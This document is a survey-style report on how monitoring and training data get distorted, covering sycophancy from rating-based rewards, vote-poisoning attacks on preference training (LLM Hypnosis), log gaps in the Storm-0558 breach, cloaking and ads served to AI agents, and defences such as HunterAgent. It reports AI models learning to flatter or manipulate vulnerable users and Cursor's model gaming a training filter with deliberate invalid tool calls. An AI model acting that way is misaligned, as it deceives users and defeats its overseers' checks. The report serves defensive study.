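| Weight of ratings (*w*) | Accurate answer: 1.0 + 0.4*w* | Flattering answer: 0.9 + 0.7*w* |
|---|---|---|
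| 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 1/3 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.25 |

The flattering answer gets the higher total reward once *w* exceeds one third, which is a quarter of the total weight. At that threshold, the main reward is still higher for the accurate answer and has more weight than the ratings.

Two changes can also have this effect together even if each is harmless alone. With *w* at 0.25, the accurate answer wins by 1.10 to 1.075. Suppose another change raises the flattering answer's main score from 0.9 to 0.94. Without ratings, the accurate answer still wins by 1.00 to 0.94, but with both changes the flattering answer wins by 1.115 to 1.10. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately before combining them, and each part of the April update had looked beneficial on its own.

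### Why the checks approved the update

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model did well on automated evaluations, and a small group of users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision.

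The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that has learned to win approval will probably do well on a test that measures approval, so the test was not a fully independent check. The expert testers were more independent, but there were few of them, and they were not required to check for sycophancy. None of the automated evaluations before release measured it either.

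OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so the episode doesn't show that a company should always follow its testers' instincts.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and give hands-on testing more weight. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if the A/B results were good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It kept ratings but said it would change how it collects and uses them to put much more weight on long-term satisfaction.

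### What happened when Meta changed the weights

OpenAI has not published the weights it used, but Han and colleagues published theirs. They trained three versions of a Meta chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

The version that gave hearts a weight of 0.1 received 9.7 percent more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28 percent more. Helpfulness scores fell, especially at the higher weight, and safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions. With too much emphasis on hearts, the chatbot also began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

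Nie and colleagues had a similar problem with the twelfth version of their chatbot. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored the new version's answers above the previous version's 70.7 percent of the time, which was unusually high. A reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In the A/B test, one measure of chatbot use fell by 2.9 percent. The training had exploited errors in the first reward model without improving the chatbot.

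They now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and aim to keep these preference rates below 65 percent. They also decided to use predicted ratings to help rank several candidate answers, the best of which become training examples, rather than as a direct reward. This limits the influence of ratings but does not remove it.

### Deliberate votes

In the calculation above, someone could make the flattering answer win without changing the weights. If *w* were 0.25, they would only have to raise that answer's rating from 0.7 to above 0.8. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether an ordinary user could change a model this way.

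The attacker in the study can write prompts and vote on answers, but cannot write the answers or see the training data. The attacker words the prompts so that the model sometimes gives a true statement and sometimes a false one, then votes for the false one. The votes later enter the training data, and the model may become more likely to give the false statement even when someone else asks an ordinary question.

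In the main tests, the researchers trained a small open model, Zephyr-7B, on 2,000 rated answers. About 200 of these came from the simulated attacker, and the rest were ordinary examples from a public dataset. They then asked the model to choose between a sound answer and the one the attacker had promoted:

| What the attacker promoted | How often the model chose it after training |
|---|---|
| The claim that an invented animal exists | 51% or 65%, depending on the prompts |
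| False financial news | 80.7% |
| Code that skips a security check | 53% |

Before the training, the model chose the claim about the animal 5 percent of the time and the false news 34 percent. Its score on a short general-knowledge test hardly changed, so a company that ran only such a test would not have noticed the attack.

The attack was much less effective when the model had to answer in its own words. The model still answered questions about the animal and the news as before after training on up to 5,000 rated answers, with as many as 40 percent from the attacker. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 answers, 16 percent of the model's replies contained the false claims. Insecure code was the exception, appearing in 60 percent of the model's open-ended solutions after only about 200 votes. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening a behavior the model already has is easier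 than teaching it a new fact.

The effects were several times smaller with a different training method. The main tests used KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. With DPO, which learns from pairs of answers, the figure for the invented animal was 11 percent in the two-choice test and 5 percent in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call these effects comparable to those with KTO.

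### What the experiment assumed

The researchers simulated the votes and did not attack a live service. They separately tested the prompts on a stronger model, GPT-5, which gave the false statement 43 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent they wanted. This shows that an attacker could get GPT-5 to produce false answers to vote for, but not that OpenAI would train on the votes.

The simulated company also trained its model directly on the ratings, without filtering them or limiting the number per person. OpenAI and Meta have described less direct methods, in which ratings are one of several signals. A reward model trained on a few hundred votes for an invented animal might learn nothing about animals, or might never score an answer about one. Hillel and colleagues did not test either possibility.

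The attacker's votes also made up a large share of the data. Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of votes matters more than the share, because ordinary ratings concern other subjects and do not cancel the false ones. In their most diluted test, 100 of the attacker's examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false news 73 percent of the time. But 200 votes in a dataset the size of Han and colleagues' would be 1 in 5,000, about fifty times more diluted. Among answers with hearts, they would be 1 in 500, because the researchers had increased the share of such answers.

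There is also some theoretical reason for doubt. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that an attacker who adds false comparisons to a fixed dataset may need many of them. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies an attacker who can only reverse choices people have already made, and notes that the effect on the trained model is hard to predict. This attacker needs access to the dataset, which an ordinary user does not have.

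### Limits, filters and tests

Most earlier methods for training on unreliable preferences assumed that the mistakes were random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes versions of DPO that allow for a limited number of deliberately reversed choices. These versions could reduce the damage from votes that get past other checks.

A company could also limit how many ratings it accepts from each account. If it counted at most five per training round, an attacker would need 40 accounts to have 200 ratings counted in one round. This makes an attack harder but does not stop someone who can run many accounts.

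Community Notes, the system on X in which users rate fact-checking notes, provides more evidence about groups of accounts. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) found in simulations that up to 5 new accounts working together could get 2.1 percent of pending notes published, and up to 20 could get 69.5 percent published. A chatbot company collects far more ratings than a single note does, but few honest users will rate answers about an obscure subject, so a small group could still dominate those ratings.

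*Gaming Consensus* (2026) describes two defences for Community Notes. One looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes. The other, which X has deployed, recalculates a note's score using only ratings the system requested, so attackers can no longer choose what they rate. A chatbot company could similarly ask for ratings in a random 1 percent of conversations and train only on those. An attacker would then need about 20,000 conversations to get 200 votes counted, but the company would lose most of its honest ratings.

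Filtering out near-duplicates would also help, because an attacker has to return to the same subject many times. Nie and colleagues already remove very similar prompts and cap each chatbot character at 3 percent of the conversations. They do this to keep the data varied, but it would also remove some of a clumsy attacker's conversations.

Stricter filters can remove honest complaints. Nie and colleagues found that their chatbot often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi. If many of these users sent similar complaints about this, a filter could wrongly flag the complaints as a coordinated attack.

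A model can also learn to exploit a filter on its training data. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company behind the coding tool Cursor trained a model on its users' responses. The training program discarded examples where the model made an invalid request to a tool. The model learned to make such requests deliberately when it was likely to fail, because those failures never counted against it. The company fixed this by counting invalid requests as bad results.

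Developers can test a model before release without knowing who voted, but they must test for the right problem. A sycophancy test might have caught the GPT-4o update, but it would not reveal a false claim about an invented animal. Averages can also hide harm to a small group. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated ratings from users, only 2 percent of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while treating the rest normally.

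### What companies say about ratings today

The large chatbot companies still reserve the right to train on ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* has a similar rule for rated conversations, which the company stores for up to five years. Google uses feedback on its Gemini apps to improve its machine-learning technology, and keeps the feedback for up to three years after trained staff have reviewed it.

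These policies describe what the companies may do, but not how much weight ratings have in training or whether there is any limit per account. Google's human review might catch some false votes, though its stated purpose is to deal with problems that users report.

Privacy rules may make other checks harder. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. A company that wants to limit votes per person has to do so before removing the user's identity, or replace it with a label that links each person's votes.

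### Undoing the damage

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update within about a day because it still had the previous version and the problem was obvious. A false claim on an obscure subject might go unnoticed through several updates. By then, returning to the last clean version would also remove later improvements, and retraining could reintroduce the claim unless the company found and deleted the false votes.

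How long an error lasts also depends on how the company trains new versions. Nie and colleagues start each version from the same base model and select new examples from recent conversations, so a bad example can drop out over time. But they keep training their reward models on older data as well, which could carry an error into later versions.

According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), developers of coding agents still mostly use feedback from old logs in later rounds of training. Cursor, by contrast, can release a retrained model every five hours, after automated tests, using signals such as whether users keep the model's edits. This lets it correct mistakes quickly once it notices them, but OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. In that time, a model on Cursor's schedule could go through 14 rounds of training, each using responses to the previous version.

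## What a platform records and what it shows

A platform can shape what its customers know without falsifying any records, by deciding which events to record, who can see the records and how long to keep them. In 2023, such decisions determined which victims of a spying operation could find out what had happened to their email.

### The log that revealed Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group called Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, broke into Microsoft's cloud email service. It reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. The key let the group forge tokens that Microsoft's systems accepted. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

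According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the State Department discovered the break-in, not Microsoft. The department had paid for Microsoft's G5 licence, which included a log of mailbox access called MailItemsAccessed. Its analysts had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that raised an alarm when an unusual program opened a mailbox. The rule had produced false alarms before, but the analysts investigated this alarm and contacted Microsoft.

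The US cybersecurity agency CISA later re-enacted the theft of email, using ordinary tokens because it did not have the stolen key. It concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Customers with cheaper licences did not have this log, and it was so large that few organisations with access analysed it in detail.

### What the other victims could check

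Microsoft told the US Commerce Department on 23 June that the department was also a victim, and switched on the extra logging. The new log covered only events from then on, and Microsoft could not supply earlier entries because it had never collected them for customers without the licence.

The Commerce Department therefore depended on Microsoft's account of the break-in. Microsoft first said the intruders had taken data on 21 June, but records it provided later showed they had gained access by 6 June. The British victims also lacked the extra logs, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

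Other customers had the same problem when they tried to rule out a break-in. Microsoft advised them to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. But an analyst quoted by Directions on Microsoft (2023) pointed out that customers with the common E3 licence could no longer see logs from before June 2023, and those with the more expensive E5 licence could see none from before September 2022. Even E5 customers who found nothing in their remaining logs had therefore learned little about the first 17 months.

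### Why the log cost extra

Detailed logs take up a lot of storage, and customers differ in how much they want to keep. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* cites these differences as a reason for offering several options. It does not explain why customers had to pay extra for records of email access.

The Cyber Safety Review Board said that charging for security logs "should stop." It recommended that cloud companies record all access to customers' business data, including access by the companies' own staff, and keep the records for at least six months at no extra charge. The strongest argument for this is that customers cannot easily judge the value of a log they don't have. However, cloud companies could recover the cost by raising prices for everyone.

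Microsoft had already changed its policy by then. In July 2023, eight days after disclosing the break-in, it promised standard customers the email-access logs and more than 30 other types of log. It also doubled the default storage period to 180 days.

The change took longer than planned. The first new logs were due in September 2023, but Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) reported that some would not arrive until the following year. *Increased security visibility through new Standard Logs in Microsoft Purview Audit* (arishojaswi, 2024), a May 2024 post on Microsoft's security blog, still described the 30 additional logs as something customers would get. Customers who had customised their mailbox audit settings also had to change those settings themselves, according to Microsoft's *MC711333* (2024), a notice to administrators. Those who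 missed the notice could have had no entries in a log they were entitled to.

Privacy can also be a reason to withhold information. Some of the personal accounts that Storm-0558 entered belonged to government employees. Legal restrictions initially prevented Microsoft from naming these employees to their agencies, and Microsoft recommended that the government obtain a warrant. The restrictions protected the employees' privacy but delayed their agencies' help.

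### The lost logs of September 2024

Customers can lose logs they pay for. On 2 September 2024, some of the programs that upload log data to Microsoft's internal platform began to malfunction. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for one bug in the log collection service had triggered another. Microsoft told customers in a notice quoted by Business Insider that the malfunction lasted until 19 September. ChannelE2E's *Microsoft Customer Security Logs Misplaced Due to Vulnerability* reports that the disruption continued until early October.

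Microsoft confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive that the loss of customers' security logs was partial. It affected Entra, which manages logins, and Sentinel, which searches security records for signs of an attack. Microsoft warned that the gaps could have affected Sentinel customers' ability to "detect threats, or generate security alerts", according to *microsoft warns it lost security logs of its customers for a month*.

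Microsoft said that no security compromise had caused the problem, and Business Insider found no evidence that it had led to attacks. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because the missing logs are one of the first places anyone would look for signs of an attack.

Records can also arrive incomplete. In June and July 2024, a configuration change at Microsoft left the final error result out of some login records, according to a Microsoft notice reproduced in Graphisoft's *Microsoft Incident* (2024). A program counting those errors would have found too few, although the login attempts were still in the log.

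### What a detector concludes from a gap

Most simple detectors treat a missing record as an event that did not happen. Suppose a company normally has 20 failed logins an hour, and its detector raises an alarm above 50. An attacker who guesses 80 passwords in an hour brings the total to 100. If 60 percent of the records are lost, the detector counts only 40 and raises no alarm.

A gap can also cause false alarms. A detector that learns what is normal would count about eight failed logins an hour during the gap. If it adjusted to that level, the usual 20 would look like a sudden rise once the logs returned. A rule that checks for a record of each night's backup would raise an alarm whenever that record was lost, even if the backup had worked.

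Lost alarms also make silence weaker evidence that a machine is working properly. The machine in the earlier example has a fault in 1 percent of periods, and silence normally lowers the chance of a fault to 0.05 percent. If half its alarms go missing at random, silence lowers the chance only to 0.53 percent, about ten times the normal figure. A detector that does not account for the lost alarms will still use 0.05 percent.

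A better detector would distinguish "no sign of an attack" from "not enough data". A regular test message can reveal that a log has stopped completely, but it can miss a partial loss because some of the test messages will still get through. If each machine numbers its records before sending them, the receiver can count how many are missing. Numbering would have helped in September 2024, but it would not have helped the Commerce Department in 2023, because the missing records were never created.

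Detecting a gap in the data does not reveal its cause. Ships near Hormuz switch off their transmitters to smuggle or to avoid attack, and a log can stop because of an intruder or a faulty update.

### Decoy pages for crawlers

Microsoft's logging depended on what each customer had paid for. Websites can also show different content depending on who appears to be visiting. AI companies use programs called crawlers to collect web pages, and some crawlers ignore a site's request not to crawl it. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) introduced an optional tool that leads these crawlers through a series of linked, AI-generated pages.

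When Cloudflare detects unauthorised crawling, it adds links that human visitors cannot see. These links redirect the crawler to pages of real scientific facts that have nothing to do with the site. Cloudflare used real facts because it did not want to spread misinformation.

Cloudflare chose decoys because an operator whose crawler is blocked knows to try another approach. Decoys also waste the crawler's resources and help identify it, since hardly anyone would follow four links into irrelevant text. Cloudflare said AI crawlers sent its network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1 percent of all web requests it handled.

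Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) predicts an arms race in which crawlers become stealthier, decoys become more convincing, and both sides waste energy. Cloudflare says verified crawlers and legitimate users can browse normally, but its announcement gives no false positive rate. If Cloudflare's tool wrongly flagged a legitimate research crawler, the crawler could collect irrelevant pages without receiving an error message.

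### An experiment with 10,000 websites

AI agents also fetch pages when a user asks a question. The user usually sees only the agent's answer, so they may not notice if a site gave the agent a different page from the one a person would see. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how often sites do this across the 10,000 most popular web domains.

A program that requests a page normally sends a name, called a User-Agent, such as "ChatGPT-User" or the name of a browser. The researchers requested the same pages under different names from the same computer and network. Because news, advertisements and other content change between visits, they also fetched each page three times as Chrome, at the beginning, at the end and at a random point in between. They counted a page as altered only if it differed by more than these ordinary changes could explain.

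A simple comparison would have flagged 7.2 percent of sites for treating two Chrome visits differently, nearly as many as it flagged for AI agents. The correction reduced the rate for Chrome to 0.9 percent. The method also found 97 percent of the differences that the researchers had planted on test pages.

After removing duplicates and sites they could not reach, the researchers had results for 4,705 sites:

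| Name sent with the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome (extra visit) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot | 26.2% | 4.3% |

Sites refused requests much more often than they altered pages. Most of the altered pages were not specific to AI, since sites often gave the unknown bot a different page too. Only four sites addressed AI systems in text missing from the browser's copy, and three of those were documentation sites or similar pages with notes for AI readers.

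The refusals were mostly aimed at impostors. Anyone can send the name "Claude-User", so many sites also check whether the request comes from an address that belongs to Anthropic. Chen and colleagues asked Anthropic's real fetching tool to open 180 of the pages that had been denied to their imitation, and it retrieved 77 percent of them. Checking addresses is a reasonable defence against scraping, but it disadvantages small developers who name their agents honestly and have no recognised address.

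The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what users learn. Six open models summarised the pages and answered questions about them, and another model judged whether the answers differed in substance. Two Chrome copies of the same page led to different answers up to 25 percent of the time. When a site had removed text from the agent's copy, the rate was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than for two Chrome copies.

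The method behind these figures compares only text, so it misses changed images. The researchers also could not send requests from the AI companies' own addresses, so they would probably have missed any site that altered pages only for verified agents.

A site can also be built to deceive agents. In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) describes a test site that recognised coding agents and showed them a different page from the one people saw. It misled the agent with all three models tested. This was a small demonstration on a single site, so it doesn't show how common such sites are.

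### Advertisements that only agents see

The fourth site in Chen and colleagues' study was a major news publisher that showed a bank's advertisement to AI agents but not to browsers or Google's search crawler. They matched this case to a public report about Time magazine.

Time began selling advertisements aimed at AI agents in July 2026. According to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*, Time gets more traffic from bots than from people on most days and wants to earn money from the bots. The head of its advertising partner, Mobian, argued that influencing ChatGPT could matter more than influencing any one person, because ChatGPT talks to so many people. Time labels the advertisements as sponsored, although no rule requires it to.

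In *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, Lane (2026) found advertisements on about a quarter of the pages examined. On those pages, the advertisement made up 41 to 70 percent of the data the agent received. Lane doubts that the label is enough, because many AI systems divide a page into pieces and retrieve only some of them. A piece from the middle of the advertisement could look like Time's journalism.

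Other publishers keep AI systems out. Reuters now blocks bots by default, and one of its executives said in Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers* that the agency's content costs money to create and that access "must be earned". McKay and Spina (2026) argue in *AI is eating website traffic, websites are blocking AI* that such blocking makes reliable information harder to find. Each publisher may have good reasons to block agents, but together they skew what agents can read towards sites that allow access.

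### Uber's false view for officials

Companies selected what certain users could see long before AI agents existed. In December 2014, Uber operated in Portland, Oregon, without permission, and city officials tried to order rides to catch its drivers. The Portland Bureau of Transportation found that Uber had used a program called Greyball to tag 17 accounts, 16 of which belonged to government officials.

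Greyball could ignore or cancel a tagged user's requests, or show that no cars were available, according to Fortune (2017). OPB's *What We Know About Portland's Investigation Into Uber And Greyball* describes how Greyball could also display "ghost cars" that did not exist. The ghost cars were false data, so Greyball did more than select what to show users. Uber denied 29 requests in two weeks, 26 of them from one account, according to the Portland Mercury.

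An official with a tagged account could not tell from the app whether cars were really scarce. Comparing the official's app with an ordinary customer's on the same street might have exposed the difference. The city began its investigation only in 2017, after the New York Times described the program.

### Why selection is invisible from the inside

Suppose a customer receives 1,000 records from its only supplier. There may have been only 1,000, or there may have been 1,050 and the supplier left out 50. The customer has the same records in both cases, so any test it runs on them will give the same result. The customer can detect the omission from the records only if it already knows something about what they should contain.

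Gaps in the records can expose careless selection. If an archive contains a reply but not the original email, that suggests somebody removed the original, and a jump in the numbering suggests a missing record. But a supplier could avoid leaving these gaps by removing the whole conversation, or by numbering the records after selecting them.

Buying a second product from the same supplier may not help a customer detect missing records. A fault in September 2024 affected Microsoft's login service and its security analysis service at the same time, so a customer who compared the two could have found the same gap in both.

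### What outside samples and audits can reveal

A customer can create test events and check whether they appear in the log. If the supplier omits a fraction *q* of records at random, the chance that at least one of *n* test events will be missing is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. A 95 percent chance of detecting the omission takes about 60 test events if 5 percent of records are missing, and about 300 if 1 percent are missing.

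Such tests work only if the supplier treats them like ordinary events. Uber defeated the officials' tests by recognising their accounts. Microsoft noticed CISA's re-enactment of the Storm-0558 theft while investigating the break-in. Nothing suggests that Microsoft treated the test differently, but a dishonest supplier that recognised it could have.

The tool used for a test can also distort the result. Lane first requested Time's pages with one common program and concluded that the site blocked three kinds of AI agent. A second program, using the same agent names, received the pages and the advertisements. Time's systems had apparently reacted to how the first program set up its connection. Lane now recommends repeating such tests with an unrelated program.

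Data from another source can reveal activity missing from the supplier's logs. In the Storm-0558 investigation, US authorities obtained a copy of a server that the intruders had rented from another company. The State Department had already identified 12 compromised accounts, and data on the server revealed one more.

Auditors with access to a company's staff and documents can also check its explanations. In September 2023, Microsoft said the stolen key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved after a failure. The Cyber Safety Review Board learned two months later that Microsoft had found no crash dump containing the key. Microsoft corrected its public statement in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. The board still could not determine how the intruders got the key, because Microsoft did not have the logs that would have shown it.

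## What the cases share and where they differ

The eight cases differ most in who could influence the data and how much access that took:

| Case | Who could write or withhold data | Access needed | Numbers or text | What the system did | Check that worked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network controller | Nobody on purpose; faulty software did it | None | Numbers | Planned routes for a false map or false demand | Comparing inputs with router counters | Field |
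| Power grids | Someone who controls meters or their data links | Many readings, plus the grid's equations or past data | Numbers | Estimated a false state without an alarm | Securing enough meters | Laboratory |
| Ship positions | Crews, or anyone with a transmitter | Radio or an internet feed | Both | Put a tanker that probably never existed on public maps | Ship registers and satellite images | Field |
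| IT repair agents | Any website visitor | None | Text, plus error counts | Recommended harmful repairs | Replacing visitors' text with labels | Laboratory |
| Cloud and security logs | Anyone whose text reaches a log | Often none | Text | Ran planted commands or overlooked attacks | Looking up approvals in separate records | Laboratory |
| Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare | Anyone with a public key or a web request | None | Text | Ran an attacker's code or changed domain records | One agent's own suspicion | Live services, tested by a vendor |
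| User ratings | Any user | An account | Votes | Learned to flatter users or repeat false claims | None before release | Live service for flattery, laboratory for deliberate votes |
| Platform records | The platform | Control of the service | Both | Left customers without records of a break-in | A log that some customers had paid for | Field |

The field evidence comes mostly from accidents, missing records and crude fakes, while most of the evidence on careful manipulation comes from laboratories. Careful manipulation could still be common outside laboratories, because people report false data only after they notice it, and the most convincing false data is the hardest to notice. Portland's officials learned about Uber's false app views from a newspaper more than two years later. Nobody can estimate from these cases how often monitoring data is manipulated.

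### Plausible and crude falsehoods

Checks usually caught data that looked wrong but missed false data that looked normal. The network controller would have rejected an empty map but accepted one with a third of the capacity missing. In simulated grids, one altered meter left a clear residual, while several meters with altered readings that were consistent with each other left none. Repair agents ignored orders to disregard their instructions but accepted a false explanation of errors they could see.

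A check compares data with an expectation, so an attacker who knows the expectation can try to meet it. Several unrelated checks are harder to satisfy at once. The Khat Shekan's reported draught was plausible for a loaded tanker, but the ship had no IMO number and did not appear in satellite images. Some false meter readings fitted the grid's equations but lacked the usual noise. An attacker needs to know everything the receiver might compare, which is easy if the receiver has only one log.

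### Correct reasoning from false inputs

The network controller found the best routes for the map it received, and a grid's state estimator finds the best fit for its readings, so neither program made a mistake. Krentsel and colleagues consider it impractical to remove every bug from the software that supplies such inputs, even with extensive testing or mathematical proofs, so they check the inputs while the network is running.

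The AI agents reasoned less well, and a careful engineer might have rejected some of the diagnoses they accepted. Better reasoning could therefore stop some text-based attacks, but it could not have restored the missing third of the network map. That would have required another observation, because no estimator can distinguish between two states that produce the same data.

### Numbers and text

A false number can push a program only towards actions its designers gave it. For example, a thermostat with a false reading can only switch the heating on or off. Text can include a suggestion to do something nobody planned for, such as installing software from a particular server, and a reason to do it.

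Numbers can cause harm even when they contain no instructions. In one case, a burst of failed requests determined when a repair agent started work. In another, votes changed what a chatbot told other people.

Numbers are often easier to check than text, because power flows and packet counts have to obey known laws. No equation connects the words in an error message to the cause of the error. But text is often easier to remove, because a repair agent can usually work without the name a visitor typed, while a grid operator needs the meter readings.

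### How far four remedies would help

No study has tested the four most general remedies side by side, so these ratings are rough:

| Case | Comparing independent sources | Separating untrusted fields | Signing data at its origin | Limiting action without approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network controller | Much | Little | Little | Some |
| Power grids | Much | Little | Some | Some |
| Ship positions | Much | Little | Some | Some |
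| IT repair agents | Some | Much | Little | Much |
| Cloud and security logs | Some | Some | Little | Much for commands, little for summaries |
| Sentry, Datadog and Cloudflare | Some | Some | Little | Much |
| User ratings | Some | Little | Little | Some |
| Platform records | Much | Little | Some | Little |

### Comparing independent sources

A second source helps less if one fault or one attacker can falsify both. Suppose each source is wrong 2 percent of the time for its own reasons, and a shared gateway falsifies every source another 0.5 percent of the time. One source is wrong about 2.5 percent of the time, two are both wrong 0.54 percent, and three are all wrong 0.50 percent, so the third adds almost nothing. Two sources with separate gateways would both be wrong only 0.06 percent of the time.

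Operators can easily overlook a shared route, like the one that cost two Microsoft services their logs at the same time.

False alarms also limit how much operators can compare. Krentsel and colleagues consider even a 1 percent false positive rate too high, because a network controller makes a decision every few minutes and its inputs are nearly always correct. At that rate, a check every three minutes would produce about five false alarms a day.

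### HunterAgent's results on missing and forged records

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HunterAgent*, measured what happens to an investigation when an attacker deletes or forges part of the evidence. HunterAgent uses computer logs to reconstruct the steps of an intrusion, such as one program starting another, opening a file or contacting a server. A language model suggests steps that may be missing, and a conventional program searches the surviving records for a match. For a network connection, the addresses, ports and protocol must match exactly, and the times must be close.

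A step without a match can stay in the reconstruction as a lead, but it adds a penalty to a running total. The penalty is larger if the step does not resemble known attack methods or if its timing is unusual. Once the total passes a limit, HunterAgent stops and reports that it has too little evidence. The researchers set the limit by removing single records of harmless activity and measuring the penalty for reconstructing them.

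The tests of HunterAgent used several datasets, including a public one with 11 staged intrusions on 32 Windows computers. In the results for that dataset, precision is the share of reconstructed steps that actually happened, and recall is the share of real steps that HunterAgent found. An impossible step is one that breaks the rules of the operating system, such as a program running before its file is complete.

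| What the attacker did | Precision | Recall | Reconstructions with an impossible step | Investigations that ran out of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted 10% of records | 93.1% | 88.4% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Deleted 30% | 90.4% | 81.5% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| Deleted 50% | 87.2% | 59.8% | 9.9% | 70.1% |
| Deleted 70% | 84.0% | 27.3% | 12.4% | 95.7% |
| Deleted 30% and forged 5% of network records | 81.7% | 80.4% | 14.6% | 17.1% |
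| Deleted 30% and hid 30% of one source's program-start records | 84.5% | 65.7% | 11.3% | 41.0% |
| Deleted 30%, with both the forged and the hidden records | 76.1% | 60.4% | 18.4% | 49.2% |

When records were missing, HunterAgent found fewer steps and stopped more often. Forged records raised the share of reconstructions with an impossible step from 7.0 to 14.6 percent, but the share of investigations that stopped rose by less than two percentage points. A limit on unsupported steps helps when records are missing, but forged records are harder to handle because they make false steps look supported.

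Checking the model's suggestions against other records still worked much better than having the model criticise them itself. With 30 percent of records deleted, precision was 90.4 percent when a program made these checks and 64.3 percent when the model criticised its own suggestions instead. An ordinary agent with equivalent search tools reached 46.0 percent.

These results depend on at least one source surviving outside the attacker's control. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes a defence against altered monitoring data, makes the same assumption. An intruder who controls the core of the operating system may be able to erase every source on that machine. HunterAgent would then stop, which is safer than fabricating an explanation but leaves the intrusion unexplained. The researchers also simulated the deletions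 in this dataset by removing records from existing recordings.

Few of the other systems can stop for lack of evidence. CrossCheck always classifies an input as correct or incorrect, though Krentsel and colleagues say it could easily abstain when too many router signals are missing. Bilal and colleagues propose scoring this ability in agents by taking the rate at which an agent stops when it lacks enough evidence and subtracting the rate at which it stops when it has enough. An agent that stops in 42 of 50 cases without enough evidence and in 6 of 50 cases with enough scores 0.72, while one that always stops scores zero.

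### Separating untrusted fields

AIOpsShield protected repair agents by hiding visitors' text from them, but an agent that investigates intrusions may need that text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) proposes a compromise for an agent that investigates intrusions on Amazon's cloud service. Amazon generates some fields in each log record, such as the credential used and the network address. The visitor chooses others, including file names and the text that identifies the browser. The agent's software groups records into sessions using only the fields that Amazon generates, so invented text cannot change the grouping.

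Manivannan and Alharthi also recommend shortening the visitor's fields, marking where they begin and end, and telling the model to treat them as data. Their prototype does not yet do this, so they have no results for it. In the earlier tests on security logs, similar markings made attacks less successful but did not stop them.

A label is useful only if it stays attached to the information. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites tests of agents' long-term memory in which the software merged old notes, keeping a claim but losing the restrictions that came with its source. This happened in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. Labelling each memory with how much authority its source had eliminated the unauthorised actions that followed. Sentry's AI lost similar information when it repeated a stranger's fix as its own finding.

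Software outside the model also has to create the label. In another test the paper cites, a check relied on text inside a record to identify the record's source. One planted line defeated the check in most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Linking each result to the request that produced it fixed this, because an attacker could not fake that link with text.

### What a signature proves

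A digital signature is a code that a sender calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. In the equation *y* = *h*(*x*) + *e*, a signature protects the reading *y* after the instrument has produced it but does not reduce the error *e*. For example, a thermometer beside a lamp would send the wrong temperature with a valid signature.

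Signatures would stop a stranger from forging another machine's log messages, but they would not stop a ship's crew from signing a false report of the ship's position. A web server would also sign a log entry that contains an attacker's text, since the server wrote that entry. Storm-0558 had one of Microsoft's signing keys, so Microsoft's systems accepted its forged login tokens.

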